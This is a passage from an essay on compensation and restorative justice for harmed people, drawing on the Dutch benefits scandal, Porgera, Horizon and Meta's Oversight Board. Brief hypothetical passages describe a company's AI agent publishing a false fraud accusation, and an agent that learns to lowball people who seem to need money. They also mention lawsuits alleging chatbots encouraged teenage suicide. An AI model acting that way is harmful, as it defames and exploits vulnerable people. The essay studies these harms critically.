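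CWS had about 9,000 parents waiting and could handle about 900 a year, so the last of them would have waited about ten years. It stopped taking new cases in late February 2026, and the government is sending most of the queue to the standard routes. Parents who would have preferred a careful individual investigation can no longer choose one.

### The cost of believing and the cost of checking

The repair operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government had budgeted about €11.3 billion in total. Of the €4.3 billion set aside for 2026 onward, it expected to spend around 55% on extra compensation and a quarter on running the schemes.

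SGH has been slower and more expensive than planned. The ministry dropped a target of 14,000 settlements a year as unrealistic and agreed on 4,650 for 2026. By SGH's counts, 2,053 parents had signed by March 12 and 2,880 by July 31, or about 41 more a week. At that pace, settling with the 6,181 parents in the scheme at the end of July would take nearly three years, well past the government's goal of finishing financial compensation by the end of 2027.

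In July 2026, the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that the method used by Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel (SGH) was costing more than originally calculated. SGH blames this partly on the ministry, and board member Dirk Kiers complained that officials want to see many documents proving the losses. SGH expects costs to be relatively lower in 2026.

SGH's complaint is plausible. Its board warned the evaluators in 2024 that more checks would double the time needed for each statement. The evaluators then estimated that 100 to 175 analysts could handle 300 to 350 parents a week. By March 2026, SGH needed about 120 analysts for 100 parents a week, roughly two to four times as many per parent as estimated. Both the extra checks and overoptimistic planning may explain part of that increase. Palmen also blamed the low number of settlements on fewer parents signing up than SGH had forecast. The extra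 checks may also have saved money by contributing to the fall in the average payment from €128,000 to €76,000. Nobody has shown how much of that fall came from removing unjustified items and how much from turning down parents who lacked the required documents.

The older procedures are also inefficient. By the end of 2025, judges had ordered the government's agency 17,937 times to make a decision by a set date, and it had missed the deadline in 14,083 of those cases. Independent courts couldn't make the overdue decisions themselves, even when they declared that the agency was late.

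### How far to trust the harmed person's account

Caseworkers trusted parents partly because the tax administration's own records were poor. Officials had often cut a benefit because a parent hadn't answered a letter. From 2020, caseworkers believed a parent who said the letter had never arrived if the systems held no copy of it. Some staff warned that so many letters couldn't plausibly have gone missing. In the summer of 2024, the ministry learned that the benefits service had, and was still using, a record of letters sent and replies received.

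In her March letter, Palmen acknowledged that this record might have affected earlier conversations about whether parents had been harmed. She declined to reopen the cases, and parents keep their money unless they deliberately gave false information or knew they had no right to it. The record will still be considered in later procedures such as objections. A letter on file also doesn't prove that a parent was treated fairly, since caseworkers who found one wrongful cut stopped looking for others.

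This was a reasonable way to handle the discovery. An organization that can't find its own files shouldn't be able to use their absence against the person it harmed. The European Union's revised product liability rules follow similar reasoning when they presume a defect because a company has failed to disclose evidence. But once a reliable record turns up, decision-makers should use it in new cases and listen to staff who say the old assumption looks wrong.

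SGH accepts only parents whom the government has already recognized as victims, and the government didn't recognize about 25,000 of the 69,000 applicants. SGH's experience therefore supports believing people about the size and effects of their losses after somebody has confirmed that a wrong took place. It is much weaker evidence for paying anyone who says an AI system harmed them.

The property company's logs could confirm that its agent published the false profile of the electrician. After that, she shouldn't have to prove that being called a fraud upset her or that she lost sleep over it. A modest standard payment could cover this on her word alone. For the two canceled jobs, she probably has messages from the clients, and asking for them is a small burden. If the messages didn't match her account, the person deciding should ask her why and record her answer.

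She would still be handing those messages to the company that called her a fraud. A private company doesn't have to justify its spending to taxpayers, so it has less reason than the Dutch ministry to insist on documents and more freedom to be generous. But it also has a stronger motive to use a missing document as an excuse not to pay. She could instead send her evidence to an independent checker, who would tell the company only what it owed and why.

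## Pressure on harmed people to accept what is offered

The Dutch parents gave up further claims when they signed, but they received a large sum, and an analyst had first explained the calculation to them. The electrician could receive her $500 with a form containing the same promise and have nobody to explain it to her. Her signature would then be poor evidence that she thought the company had made amends.

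The company could press a harmed person to attend a meeting she doesn't want, or to accept an apology and forgive. It could pay her only if she waives her right to sue. She could also settle for too little because her rent is due, even if everyone at the company treats her politely.

### Pressure to meet and to forgive

Researchers know most about the pressure to take part. A Department of Justice Canada literature review reports that every study it compared on victims' participation found a "small but significant group" who felt coerced. Some weren't ready to meet the offender and felt isolated or afraid. "Small" is too vague to use for estimating how often people harmed by AI would feel coerced.

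Even a mild offer can upset people. In a Dutch program that the review describes, a mediator offered to arrange repayment without the victim having to meet anyone. Most victims didn't mind the offer, but a small group found it unpleasant.

Satisfaction scores can hide this kind of pressure. In another study in the Department of Justice Canada review, many victims felt pressured, yet 71% of corporate victims and 62% of individual victims were satisfied with how the bureau running the program had handled their case. The same caution applies to the UK government's 2007 evaluation, in which 85% of victims were satisfied with their conference and 78% would recommend one to other victims, according to the Restorative Justice Council's *Ministry of Justice evaluation*. A victim whom a facilitator talked into attending would still count as satisfied if they were glad afterwards.

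Gabrielle Maxwell and Allison Morris studied New Zealand's early conferences for young offenders and reported in 1993 that about a quarter of the victims who attended felt worse afterwards. A person who agrees to a meeting out of politeness runs that risk, though the finding doesn't mean anyone had coerced these victims.

Preparation should help, because a facilitator who speaks to the victim alone can find out whether she wants to meet. The Canadian review treats her readiness as essential, along with support and a neutral mediator. But the size of the effect on pressure is hard to judge without a trial that varies preparation. A preparatory call can also add to the pressure if the caller assumes the victim's consent, as happened in Canberra. Many victims prefer to communicate through a go-between, and the electrician might too.

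Pressure to forgive is harder to count, because it may last only a few seconds, when the offender has said sorry and everyone in the circle looks at the victim. In the UK evaluation, 90% of the victims who took part received an apology, so this moment comes up in nearly every case. Many victims in the London burglary trial weren't convinced by the apology they got, and it would be useful to know what they said in reply during the meeting.

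### What the women at Porgera signed

The best-documented case of pressure to sign a waiver comes from the Porgera gold mine in Papua New Guinea, where security guards raped women from nearby communities over many years. The Canadian company Barrick Gold, the mine's majority owner from 2006 to 2015, set up a remedy program for the women in 2012 and designed it to follow the UN Guiding Principles.

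The anthropologist Biersack reports in *Olgeta Meri Igat Raits?* that 253 women came forward and the program found 137 of them eligible. Of those 137, 11 left to negotiate through outside lawyers, seven appear to have died before receiving anything, and 119 accepted. The usual package combined cash with counseling, medical costs and business training, and some women also received school fees for their children. Barrick put its average value at 23,630 kina, or about $9,250.

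In return, each woman promised never to bring a civil claim over the violence against Barrick, the mine or the association running the program, in any country. *Allegations regarding the Porgera Joint Venture remedy framework*, a 2013 opinion from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), reproduces the wording. The original version barred her from taking part in "any legal action" against them, but after criticism Barrick narrowed it to exclude criminal cases. She could still sue the guard himself. The agreement expressed regret but admitted no liability, so by Walker's standard the women gave up their claims for something that wasn't amends.

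Law clinics at Columbia and Harvard investigated the program for three years. *Righting Wrongs?* (Knuckey and Giannini, 2015) reports that many women saw no other way to get anything, because the local courts were weak and the women knew little about suing elsewhere. Several could not read what they signed. In at least one case, staff allegedly read the waiver to a woman in a language she didn't speak fluently. Some women wrongly believed that signing had barred them from criticizing Barrick at all.

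Medical need added to the pressure. EarthRights International, the group that represented the eleven women who left the program, describes a woman who still had pain when she walked. She was angry at the offer but felt unable to refuse it because she needed medical treatment. Barrick later clarified that eligible women could get medical care without signing, but Knuckey and Giannini spoke to several who said they got it only after signing.

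### What outside lawyers changed

Barrick had foreseen that the women would need legal advice. The program paid for an adviser, who told women that she was their lawyer. But she worked in the program's office, and several women assumed that she represented the company or the firm running the program. She explained the process and the waiver but, according to Knuckey and Giannini, didn't advise women on whether a lawsuit abroad was feasible. EarthRights said that she didn't ask its clients what they wanted or argue for it. The program also had money to help women hire their own lawyers, but Barrick reported that none of them used it.

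The eleven women with outside lawyers reportedly received about 200,000 kina each, compared with about 20,000 in a typical package. The exact figure isn't public, and Barrick Gold's *Barrick response* describes the terms as confidential. When the other women heard about the larger payments, they protested. Barrick then paid each of them another 30,000 kina, which brought their totals to around 50,000.

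The eleven could also threaten to sue, so having a lawyer doesn't by itself explain this gap. Their injuries may also have differed from the others', but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap, because the program gave nearly identical packages to women who had suffered very different violence. EarthRights International knows of no woman who refused the waiver without its help. The right to refuse evidently did little for women who didn't know what they would do after refusing.

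### Barrick's defense and the dispute over fairness

Barrick Gold replied that it had acted in good faith, had demanded no proof from claimants, and had reached a compromise in which both sides chose certainty. This is partly persuasive, because many of the women would probably have received nothing from a court, and a company may pay more if it knows that a case is over. But certainty was much more valuable to Barrick than to a woman who didn't know what her claim might be worth.

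OHCHR found no outright ban on such waivers in international standards, but it did find a presumption against them "as far as possible", and it wanted any waiver to be narrow. It hadn't investigated how the program worked in practice.

A later review did, and Barrick Gold paid for it. That review, *Pillar III on the Ground* (Aftab 2016), praised the program's design but found that the people running it did not appear to have ensured that all its protections were respected. According to an extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre website, claimants went through a process they "did not understand". Aftab nonetheless judged the remedies "equitable, even generous", and Barrick has since cited that finding in its defense.

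EarthRights International disputes the calculation used to call the packages "generous". The review compared them with $60,000 that an international court had awarded to a rape victim in Mexico. It treated that award as equivalent to about $9,800 in Papua New Guinea, where average incomes were about six times lower. Adjusting for prices instead makes the award equivalent to roughly $80,000, ten times the typical package of about $8,000. EarthRights has the better argument, because people with lower incomes don't suffer less pain or humiliation.

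The women also faced pressure at home. Most of the 62 women Aftab's team interviewed said male relatives had threatened or abused them to get the money. Aftab partly blames the decision to pay mostly in cash, which the women had asked for. EarthRights answers that the choice was the women's to make, and that the program could have offered relocation or followed up with them afterwards.

It isn't clear how typical Porgera is. *How signing a waiver in human rights cases favors the powerful* (Gilbert, 2022) summarizes the work of the legal researcher Justin Jos Poonjatt, who compares such waivers to "making a deal while a gun is held to your head". He could read the ones he studied only because campaigners had made them public.

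### Settlements over teenagers' deaths

AI companies' settlements with bereaved families are even more secret. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, agreed to settle several lawsuits. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides linked*, reports that the families alleged the chatbot had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves or caused other psychological harm. One plaintiff was Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died in February 2024. The teenagers had used the chatbots, but parents who hadn't are close to being harmed third parties with respect to their own loss.

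Dawn quotes a court filing that describes a mediated settlement "to resolve all claims between them". ABC 17 News reports settlements in four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The announcements didn't disclose the terms, including what the companies paid, whether they admitted anything, or whether the families may talk about the settlements. Undisclosed terms don't prove that anyone signed a confidentiality clause. About a week later, Character.AI and the families' law firm promised in a joint statement to keep working together on young people's safety.

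These families were in a much stronger position than the women at Porgera. They had their own lawyers and cases already in court, and Garcia had been suing for more than a year. This gave them some protection against a bad deal, though a grieving parent may still settle because she can't face a trial. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. This did not give them a general right to change their minds.

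Keeping settlement terms secret also affects families who sue later. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new lawsuits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. If OpenAI makes those plaintiffs an offer, they can't compare it with what Character.AI and Google paid unless somebody publishes the terms.

### Apologies that cost nothing

An AI system could also change how companies press people to forgive. If staff spent 20 minutes on a letter to each of the 3,000 tradespeople in the earlier example, the letters would take 1,000 hours. A language model could write them all in minutes, each mentioning the recipient's trade and lost clients. Some people who would otherwise have heard nothing would get an explanation. But the company could also keep writing to people until they answered, at almost no cost.

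In *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools*, Doan and Seering (2025) describe a small field study of ApoloBot, a tool they built to arrange apologies on Discord, a chat platform where volunteers moderate many of the communities. When one member harms another, a moderator uses the bot to mute the offender for a set time. The bot then asks the victim privately whether she would like an apology, and she can describe what she wants it to cover. If she asks for one, the bot tells the offender that a suitable apology could end the mute early. The offender writes the apology, and the moderator reads it and, if it is acceptable, passes it to the victim, who has the final say. If she accepts, the moderator can lift the mute.

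Anyone can decline at any stage, and the offender then stays muted for the original time. This is a good default because a victim who declines loses no protection. The electrician, by contrast, loses $500 if she refuses the company's offer.

The design still puts some pressure on the victim, because the offender's release depends on her answer. She may accept a poor apology because she feels responsible for the punishment or fears that he will blame her. The offender also has a reason to apologize even if he isn't sorry. Letting the moderator decide when to end the mute would ease both problems but give the victim less power.

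Doan and Seering interviewed 16 moderators. Six installed the bot for four weeks, but only two used it, because the other four had no suitable case. The researchers didn't interview victims, so the study can't show whether any felt pressured. Some moderators expected members to abuse the system or turn the apologies into jokes, a reasonable fear in a gaming community full of strangers.

The simplest way for the company to protect the electrician would be to send one apology and not ask whether she accepts it. She can reply if she wants to.

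### When the company's AI does the bargaining

The property company could also let an AI agent negotiate the payment. The agent could bargain with all 3,000 tradespeople at once and answer every objection at any hour, for as long as each of them kept replying. The electrician might accept too little just to end the conversation.

The agent would also have more information than the person harmed. After a few hundred conversations, it might have learned that people who mention rent tend to accept $600, and offer them that amount. This would exploit poor people even though no employee had decided to. A company that uses an agent should therefore keep the conversations for an outside body to inspect, and should not let the agent base its offers on how badly someone seems to need money.

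She could ask an AI system of her own for advice. It could explain the waiver in plain language and draft a counteroffer at any hour, which few lawyers would do for a $3,700 claim. But it couldn't tell her what the other tradespeople had received unless the company published the figures.

### Holding out for too much

Companies have the opposite worry, that if a case stays open until the harmed person is satisfied, she can demand $20,000 for a loss of $3,700 and wait for the company to tire of the dispute. A company that gives in may face the same demand from everyone else, as Barrick did when the women who had already signed asked for 200,000 kina.

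Whether the eleven women got too much depends on the comparison. At the exchange rate implied by Barrick's figures, 200,000 kina was about $78,000, close to the $80,000 benchmark that EarthRights calculated from the Mexican award. EarthRights represented the women, so it isn't neutral about the benchmark. But by that measure, the women who held out got roughly what they were due, and those who signed early got too little.

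Accepting too little also seems to be a more common problem than refusing unreasonably. At Porgera 119 women signed and eleven held out, and in the Dutch scheme far more parents signed than declined. We can't tell from these numbers how many of the refusals were unreasonable, but they aren't evidence that many people will hold out if they can.

The company can limit the damage without taking away her veto. It can correct the profile, pay the $3,700 it believes it owes, and let her ask an ombudsman for the rest. The case stays open, but neither side gains much by stalling. Some courts go further and make claimants who turned down a good offer pay part of the other side's legal costs. This discourages holding out, but it would also scare people with small claims into accepting bad offers.

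### Which safeguards would help

The Porgera case strongly supports independent advice from someone who is free to negotiate and doesn't work from the company's office. Offering to pay for a lawyer isn't enough if nobody takes up the offer. For small claims, an hour with a free advice service would be more realistic, and the adviser should know what other people have received.

A company could, at little cost, let people cancel a settlement within, say, 14 days. This would help someone who signed in the middle of a persuasive conversation, but not someone who couldn't read the form or has already spent the money on rent. An early payment with no conditions would help that second person more.

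No company should demand a waiver in return for an apology, a correction or medical care. These are part of the repair, and withholding them prolongs the harm. The same rule should cover money the company admits it owes.

Knuckey and Giannini suggest deducting what the person has already received from any later award. If the electrician took $500 now and an ombudsman later awarded her $3,700, the company would pay another $3,200. She couldn't collect twice, which was one of Barrick's stated worries, and she could accept the first offer without giving up her claim to more. The company would lose the certainty that the case was over, and might offer less as a result. That is a reasonable trade-off in a small case where she has no lawyer. In a large case, a person with her own lawyer could reasonably choose to sell that certainty, as long as the company pays for it separately and she can see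 how much of the total is for her silence or her promise not to sue.

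## Whether a process paid for by the wrongdoer can be trusted

The electrician can't afford an adviser or an ombudsman, so the property company is the obvious party to pay. But Barrick paid for both the legal adviser at Porgera and the review that called its packages generous, and critics distrusted both. How far such distrust is justified depends on what the paying company controls besides the money.

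### How a company can bend a process it pays for

Capture occurs when a process comes to favour the interests of those who fund, design or run it. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971 by arguing that industries often obtain regulation that serves them. A regulator at least starts out separate from the industry, but if the property company sets up a panel to hear complaints about its agent, it can shape the panel before the first complaint arrives.

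Even if the company promises never to interfere in a case, it still funds the panel, so the members know it may cut next year's budget if they make generous awards. It appoints the members, and can pick people who already think most complaints are exaggerated. It writes the rules, which could cap awards at $1,000 or exclude anyone who wasn't a customer. It holds the evidence, so the panel sees only the logs the company hands over. It can also end the process once claims become expensive. The members could be honest and still give the electrician too little because of a cap or a missing log.

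A safeguard for one of these channels may not protect the others. For example, funding the panel five years in advance would protect its budget but wouldn't give it access to the logs.

### Faulty accounting software at the Post Office

Horizon, the software behind Britain's Post Office scandal, was an accounting system, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and from about September 1999 the Post Office installed it in branches that postmasters ran under contract. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs sometimes made Horizon show losses that didn't exist. The Post Office insisted that the data was accurate, held postmasters liable for the false losses and prosecuted many of them. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and thousands more were held responsible for money that had never gone missing.

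The case is relevant to AI because one company built the system, another used it, and the people it harmed had little means of checking the data used against them. But unlike the electrician, postmasters worked with the system every day, so they weren't strictly third parties, although their families came closer. The Post Office also belongs to the state, so members of parliament (MPs) regularly question its managers in public. A private AI company might face far less scrutiny.

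### Who ran the compensation schemes

Four schemes pay compensation for Horizon. "The department" below is the Department for Business and Trade, the Post Office's only shareholder.

| Scheme | Who can claim | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | Postmasters wrongly held liable for shortfalls who had no conviction and hadn't joined the group lawsuit | The Post Office, with appeals to the department since 2025 |
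| Group Litigation Order Scheme | 492 of the 555 people who sued the Post Office together | The department |
| Overturned Convictions Scheme | People whose convictions the courts overturned, or whose prosecutions failed | The Post Office, then the department from June 2025 |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People whose convictions Parliament quashed | The department |

The shortfall scheme is the best test of capture, because the Post Office made most of the decisions. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *The Horizon Shortfall Scheme*, a chapter of the inquiry's first volume, describes how the scheme worked after its launch in May 2020. Post Office employees decided who was eligible, and nobody independent heard challenges to their decisions. The Post Office's law firm assessed each claim. A panel of a senior lawyer and experts in accountancy and retail then recommended a sum, which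 the Post Office could reject.

A claimant who refused the offer could ask for a meeting with the Post Office, then a second meeting, then mediation. The next step was the small-claims court or, for claims above £10,000, arbitration. A Post Office director's evidence suggested that claimants who went to arbitration would pay half the arbitrator's fees.

The scheme also limited claims in less obvious ways. It admitted only people with a direct Post Office contract, which shut out their families, and it paid nothing towards a lawyer's help with the claim form. Guidance on claiming for knock-on losses came out in late September 2020, after the original deadline, although the Post Office extended it to November.

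The Post Office and the government did agree to one rule that favored claimants. The panels would generally accept a claimant's evidence unless something contradicted it, since few postmasters could meet a court's standard of proof.

The Post Office had expected about 300 claims but received 2,523 by the November deadline. It couldn't afford to pay them, and in March 2021 the department formally took over the cost.

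### What the Post Office offered

By the end of July 2024, the Post Office had made 2,895 offers and claimants had accepted 2,424, or nearly 84%. But in a survey that summer, described in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Has “Full and Fair Redress” been delivered to Claimants in all schemes?*, 59% of those who had accepted were dissatisfied with the amount, and only 15% said they had accepted because they were satisfied with it. Williams suggested that others were worn down, anxious or desperate for money.

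Among people who had claimed less than £20,000, 73% received an offer for exactly what they had asked, compared with 26% of those who had claimed more than £100,000. Large claims may contain more items that a claimant can't support, so this gap alone doesn't prove bias. Full payment of a small claim doesn't prove fairness either, because many people without lawyers probably asked for too little.

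What happened after claimants refused a first offer is harder to excuse. Their lawyers gave the inquiry examples of offers that then rose by more than £100,000. Williams concluded that in difficult and substantial claims the Post Office and its advisers had too often taken an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude", and that this had lowered settlements.

In 2024 the government introduced a fixed sum of £75,000 for anyone who preferred it to an individual assessment, and topped up earlier settlements to the same level. About 1,800 people qualified for a top-up, nearly three-quarters of those who had settled. Williams thought it likely that many had undervalued their claims, but he was also strongly inclined to think that many now had more than they were due. The number of top-ups therefore doesn't show that the Post Office had underpaid three-quarters of those who settled.

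People who took the fixed sum gave up any right to appeal, and they had to choose without funded legal advice. Williams called this "unconscionable and wholly unfair", according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* (2025).

The Business and Trade Committee, a group of MPs that monitors the department, found much the same problems eight months later. New Law Journal's *Post Office redress system 'unacceptable'* (2026) reports the committee's finding that appeals "routinely" overturned and increased the scheme's offers. One of the committee's examples was an award that rose from £20,000 to £854,000 on appeal, according to a summary of its *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2026).

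Claims were also slow. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports the committee's averages of 143 days to issue a fixed-sum offer, against a target of 30, and 450 days for an assessed claim. Some people had waited far longer. The committee's chair said in January 2026 that only about 40 of the claims received by March 2021 were concluded between January and November 2025.

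### What the appeals show about capture

Since the appeals process opened in May 2025, claimants have been able to get a fresh assessment from the department's caseworkers. If the claimant and the department still disagree, the case can go to an independent panel whose decision binds the department. The claimant can't end up with less than the Post Office had offered, so appealing carries little risk. The department also pays for the claimant's lawyer.

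In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Joanne Hanley of the Post Office said that legal advice makes a big difference between the first claim and the appeal. Higher awards on appeal could therefore come from a fairer decision-maker, a better-prepared claim or both. The people with the worst offers also had the most reason to appeal, and a jump to £854,000 is weak evidence of the typical increase.

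However, the government funded both the Post Office's first offers and the larger awards on appeal, so after March 2021 the Post Office wasn't protecting its own money. It may have kept the habits of a defendant, or its lawyers may have feared approving too much public money. Either way, the evidence suggests that replacing the payer would have helped claimants less than giving them a lawyer and a different decision-maker.

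The Post Office's control of the records also caused problems. Carl Creswell, the department's director for Post Office policy, said in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that officials had struggled to get documents from the Post Office. He thought its records were so poor that in 2019 its own advisers hadn't known how many people Horizon had affected. An outside decision-maker would have had to rely on the same records.

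### How the government and the Post Office replied

In October 2025 the government promised to appoint a senior lawyer to oversee the shortfall scheme and published a definition of "full and fair" redress (UK Government, *Government responds to Horizon Inquiry report recommendations*). It closed the scheme to new claims at the end of January 2026, two months later than Williams had proposed. By May it had drafted guidance that would let people who had accepted the £75,000 seek permission to appeal (Parallel Parliament, *Horizon Shortfall Scheme*, 2026).

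The government left the complex cases with the Post Office, even though the Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, had asked it to take them away. He told MPs in January 2026 that it "just is not right" for the Post Office to handle claims that needed judgment. The minister responsible, Blair McDougall, answered that the department lacked the staff and expertise to take them over. In a letter that May, the Post Office (2026) defended continuing to handle the remaining cases. McDougall (2026) promised in *Letter from the Minister for Small Business and Economic Transformation* to resolve the overwhelming majority of claims by the end of the year.

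By June the government had paid more than £1.5 billion to 12,600 people across the schemes. Creswell asked MPs to judge the department on that record, but he also said it had been "a mistake" to let the Post Office run the shortfall scheme. He added that independent panel members were making the final decisions, which doesn't match the inquiry's account of a panel that could only make recommendations.

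### A separate programme for apologies

Williams also recommended that the Post Office, Fujitsu and the department report on a programme of restorative justice. The three hired the Restorative Justice Council, a British organization with over 25 years' experience, to ask postmasters what they wanted. Department for Business and Trade (2025) reports that the three funders stayed away from its listening sessions at the council's request.

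*Rebuilding Trust* (Simon, 2025), by the council's chief executive, reports what 145 participants said. They wanted personal written apologies, public recognition that they had done nothing wrong, and direct contact with Fujitsu's chief executive. They also asked for mental health care, business grants and scholarships. Some requests would have been costly or embarrassing for the funders. Participants wanted senior leaders who had hidden the defects to return their bonuses, and they wanted the Post Office to pay penalties if it missed outcomes agreed in the restorative process.

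The programme opened in April 2026. The Department for Business and Trade's *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (2026) says the three organizations will support it for up to five years initially. Postmasters and their families can meet staff from any of the three and hear an apology in person, with a facilitator from the council present. The Post Office's *Restorative Justice Council launches national, independent programme for Horizon Scandal* adds that people who don't want a meeting can exchange letters through the council or have someone listen to them. Neither announcement mentions the penalties. In October 2025 the funders hoped to give postmasters a place in the programme's governance, but the March announcement doesn't say whether postmasters got one.

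The programme is sensibly kept separate from compensation, so people don't have to sit through an apology to get paid, and they don't lose money if they refuse to forgive. But this also means that a postmaster who tells a Post Office manager how a low offer has hurt her can't get the offer raised in that meeting.

The separation suits Fujitsu as well. Paul Patterson, a Fujitsu director, told the Business and Trade Committee in January 2026 that the company accepted a moral obligation to contribute to compensation but had set no money aside, because it was waiting for the inquiry's final report. MPs were incredulous. The compensation bill stood at about £1.8 billion, and extensions to Fujitsu's existing government contracts since 2024 were worth around £500 million if they ran their full length. Meetings and a listening service cost very little by comparison. The participants in the pilot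 had made a similar complaint, that words alone weren't enough.

Patterson had also met Lost Chances, a group for postmasters' children, but now wanted such contact to go through the council, which had advised that unstructured meetings can do harm. The advice is sensible, but following it makes a programme that Fujitsu helps to fund the main way for these families to reach Fujitsu.

It is too early to say how many people the programme has helped. The pilot had involved more than 250 people by March 2026, mostly through consultation, while the shortfall scheme alone had received about 14,000 claims by June. The Post Office reports on its restorative justice page that its senior staff have held over 70 meetings with people affected, as part of an effort that began before the programme. The Restorative Justice Council's July update, *Putting Postmasters at the Centre of the Horizon Response*,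 describes the work as independent and voluntary but gives no figure for take-up.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays for an Oversight Board that has more formal protection. The board began taking cases in October 2020 and reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. A person defamed by a post can ask the board to have it taken down, but the board can't award compensation or order an apology.

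Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board in 2019 and announced another $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. Meta chose the board's first four co-chairs, who then selected other members jointly with the company. The trustees formally appoint members and can't remove them because of how they decide cases.

Meta must follow the board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond publicly to the board's recommendations on wider policy. In 2023, the board ruled against a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence, and it recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

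Meta has carried out or reported progress on most of the board's recommendations, by the board's own counts. This is some evidence that the board influences Meta, though the total includes promised changes as well as finished ones, and Meta might have made some of them anyway.

The board also relies on Meta for information. In 2021 it complained that Meta hadn't been fully forthcoming about a system that gave extra review to posts by prominent users. Meta had described the system as relevant to a small number of decisions, but the board learned that it covered millions of accounts after an employee leaked documents to the press. Meta also writes the content rules that the board applies. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticized the company for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure.

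### The five channels compared

| Channel | Horizon Shortfall Scheme | Restorative programme | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The government, which owns the Post Office | The Post Office, Fujitsu and the department | Meta, through an irrevocable trust |
| Who appoints | The Post Office's own staff and law firm handled claims | The funders chose the council, which supplies the facilitators | Meta chose the first co-chairs; trustees now appoint members |
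| Who writes the rules | The Post Office, after consulting people who had sued it | The council, after consulting postmasters | Meta wrote the charter and writes the content rules |
| Who holds the evidence | The Post Office | The three funders | Meta |
| Who can end it | The government, which closed it to new claims | The funders, who can decline to renew it | Meta can't recover its money, but can stop adding more |

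Of the three processes, the Oversight Board has the best protection for its money and its members, and the restorative programme gave the people harmed the most say in its design. In all three, the organization responsible for the original decisions holds the evidence, and an AI company would find this the easiest weakness to exploit. A postmaster had her own branch's paperwork, but the electrician has nothing that shows how the agent confused her with somebody else.

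### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for giving people their own lawyer and a fresh decision by somebody else. The Horizon appeals and the case of the eleven women at Porgera who had outside lawyers both suggest that these safeguards help, but neither shows how much each safeguard contributes by itself.

Binding decisions also seem to work better than advice. Meta removed the video because that decision was binding, but left the accounts alone because it was free to ignore the advice about them. Removing one video cost Meta almost nothing, however, so the case doesn't show that it would obey an expensive ruling as readily. The independent panel for Horizon appeals is a better model because its decisions bind the department to pay.

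Fixed sums leave a biased decision-maker with less to decide. The Post Office processed about 1,000 claims under the shortfall scheme in 2024 and 8,000 in 2025, when most were for the fixed sum of £75,000. But that amount was a windfall for some people and far too little for others. Williams feared that the growing bill for fixed sums would make officials less generous with the large claims that still needed an assessment.

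A funded body can also show some independence by publishing material its funders would rather not read. The Restorative Justice Council did this when it printed the demands for penalties and the return of bonuses in a report addressed to the organizations that would have to pay. This is good evidence that the funders didn't control the report, though it doesn't show that the council can compel them to do anything.

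Other safeguards are supported mostly by assertion. The council, the Post Office and Fujitsu all call the restorative programme independent, as in Fujitsu's *Update from the Restorative Justice Council on the Horizon Programme* (2026), but such a claim proves very little when it comes from the funders or the body they pay. The senior lawyer overseeing the shortfall scheme had made recommendations by May 2026, but whether they will raise first offers is not yet known. Giving harmed people a place in a programme's governance is a promising idea, but the Horizon programme has not yet tested it.

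Independence from the wrongdoer doesn't guarantee a good process either. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government compensation schemes* (2026) examined seven schemes, of which only the one for people infected by contaminated blood is run independently of the organization responsible for the harm. The head of a patients' charity told the committee that the government had designed that scheme without involving victims. In the committee's survey of people who had used government schemes, 76% found claiming distressing or retraumatizing. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer, and because the figure combines all the schemes, it can't show whether the independent one did better.

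### The case for taking the money

Without the wrongdoer's money, the process might not exist. Fujitsu alone paid for the pilot's listening service. Few charities could afford to run a national programme for five years, and a postmaster whom the Post Office had bankrupted couldn't. If taxpayers paid, the wrongdoer wouldn't have to pay to repair the harm it caused.

Gareth Davies, who had been the department's top official before moving to the Home Office, took this argument further in his evidence to the Public Accounts Committee. He understood why claimants distrusted an organization that had wronged them, but he thought such an organization should be responsible for redress and shouldn't outsource it.

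Nobody else can properly pay or apologize on the Post Office's behalf, but it doesn't follow that the Post Office should also value the claims. A funder doesn't always get the results it would prefer. The Dutch foundation that depended on a finance ministry contract still awarded far more than the ministry had forecast. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service separates paying from deciding more firmly. Financial firms fund it through levies and case fees, but a firm can't choose the ombudsman who hears a complaint or stop paying because it lost.

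Williams wanted a standing public body to design and run redress schemes for people wronged by public bodies. The government had planned to make a statement on the idea by summer 2026 but hadn't done so when the Public Accounts Committee reported in September. The Cabinet Office worried that a single body couldn't tailor its schemes to each group of victims.

Levies could also pay for an ombudsman for AI deployers, provided a legislature barred the companies from choosing the ombudsman or withdrawing while claims were open. The property company could hardly set up a credible panel for one electrician, but it could afford its share of a levy.

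## Who decides when many people are harmed

An ombudsman could hear the electrician's complaint because she knows that she was harmed and which company to blame. Restorative justice depends on the same knowledge, since a facilitator can't invite a victim or wrongdoer whom nobody has identified. When an AI system causes harm, the victim or the wrongdoer may be unknown, or there may be too many victims to hold a meeting with all of them.

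### Small losses and unnoticed ones

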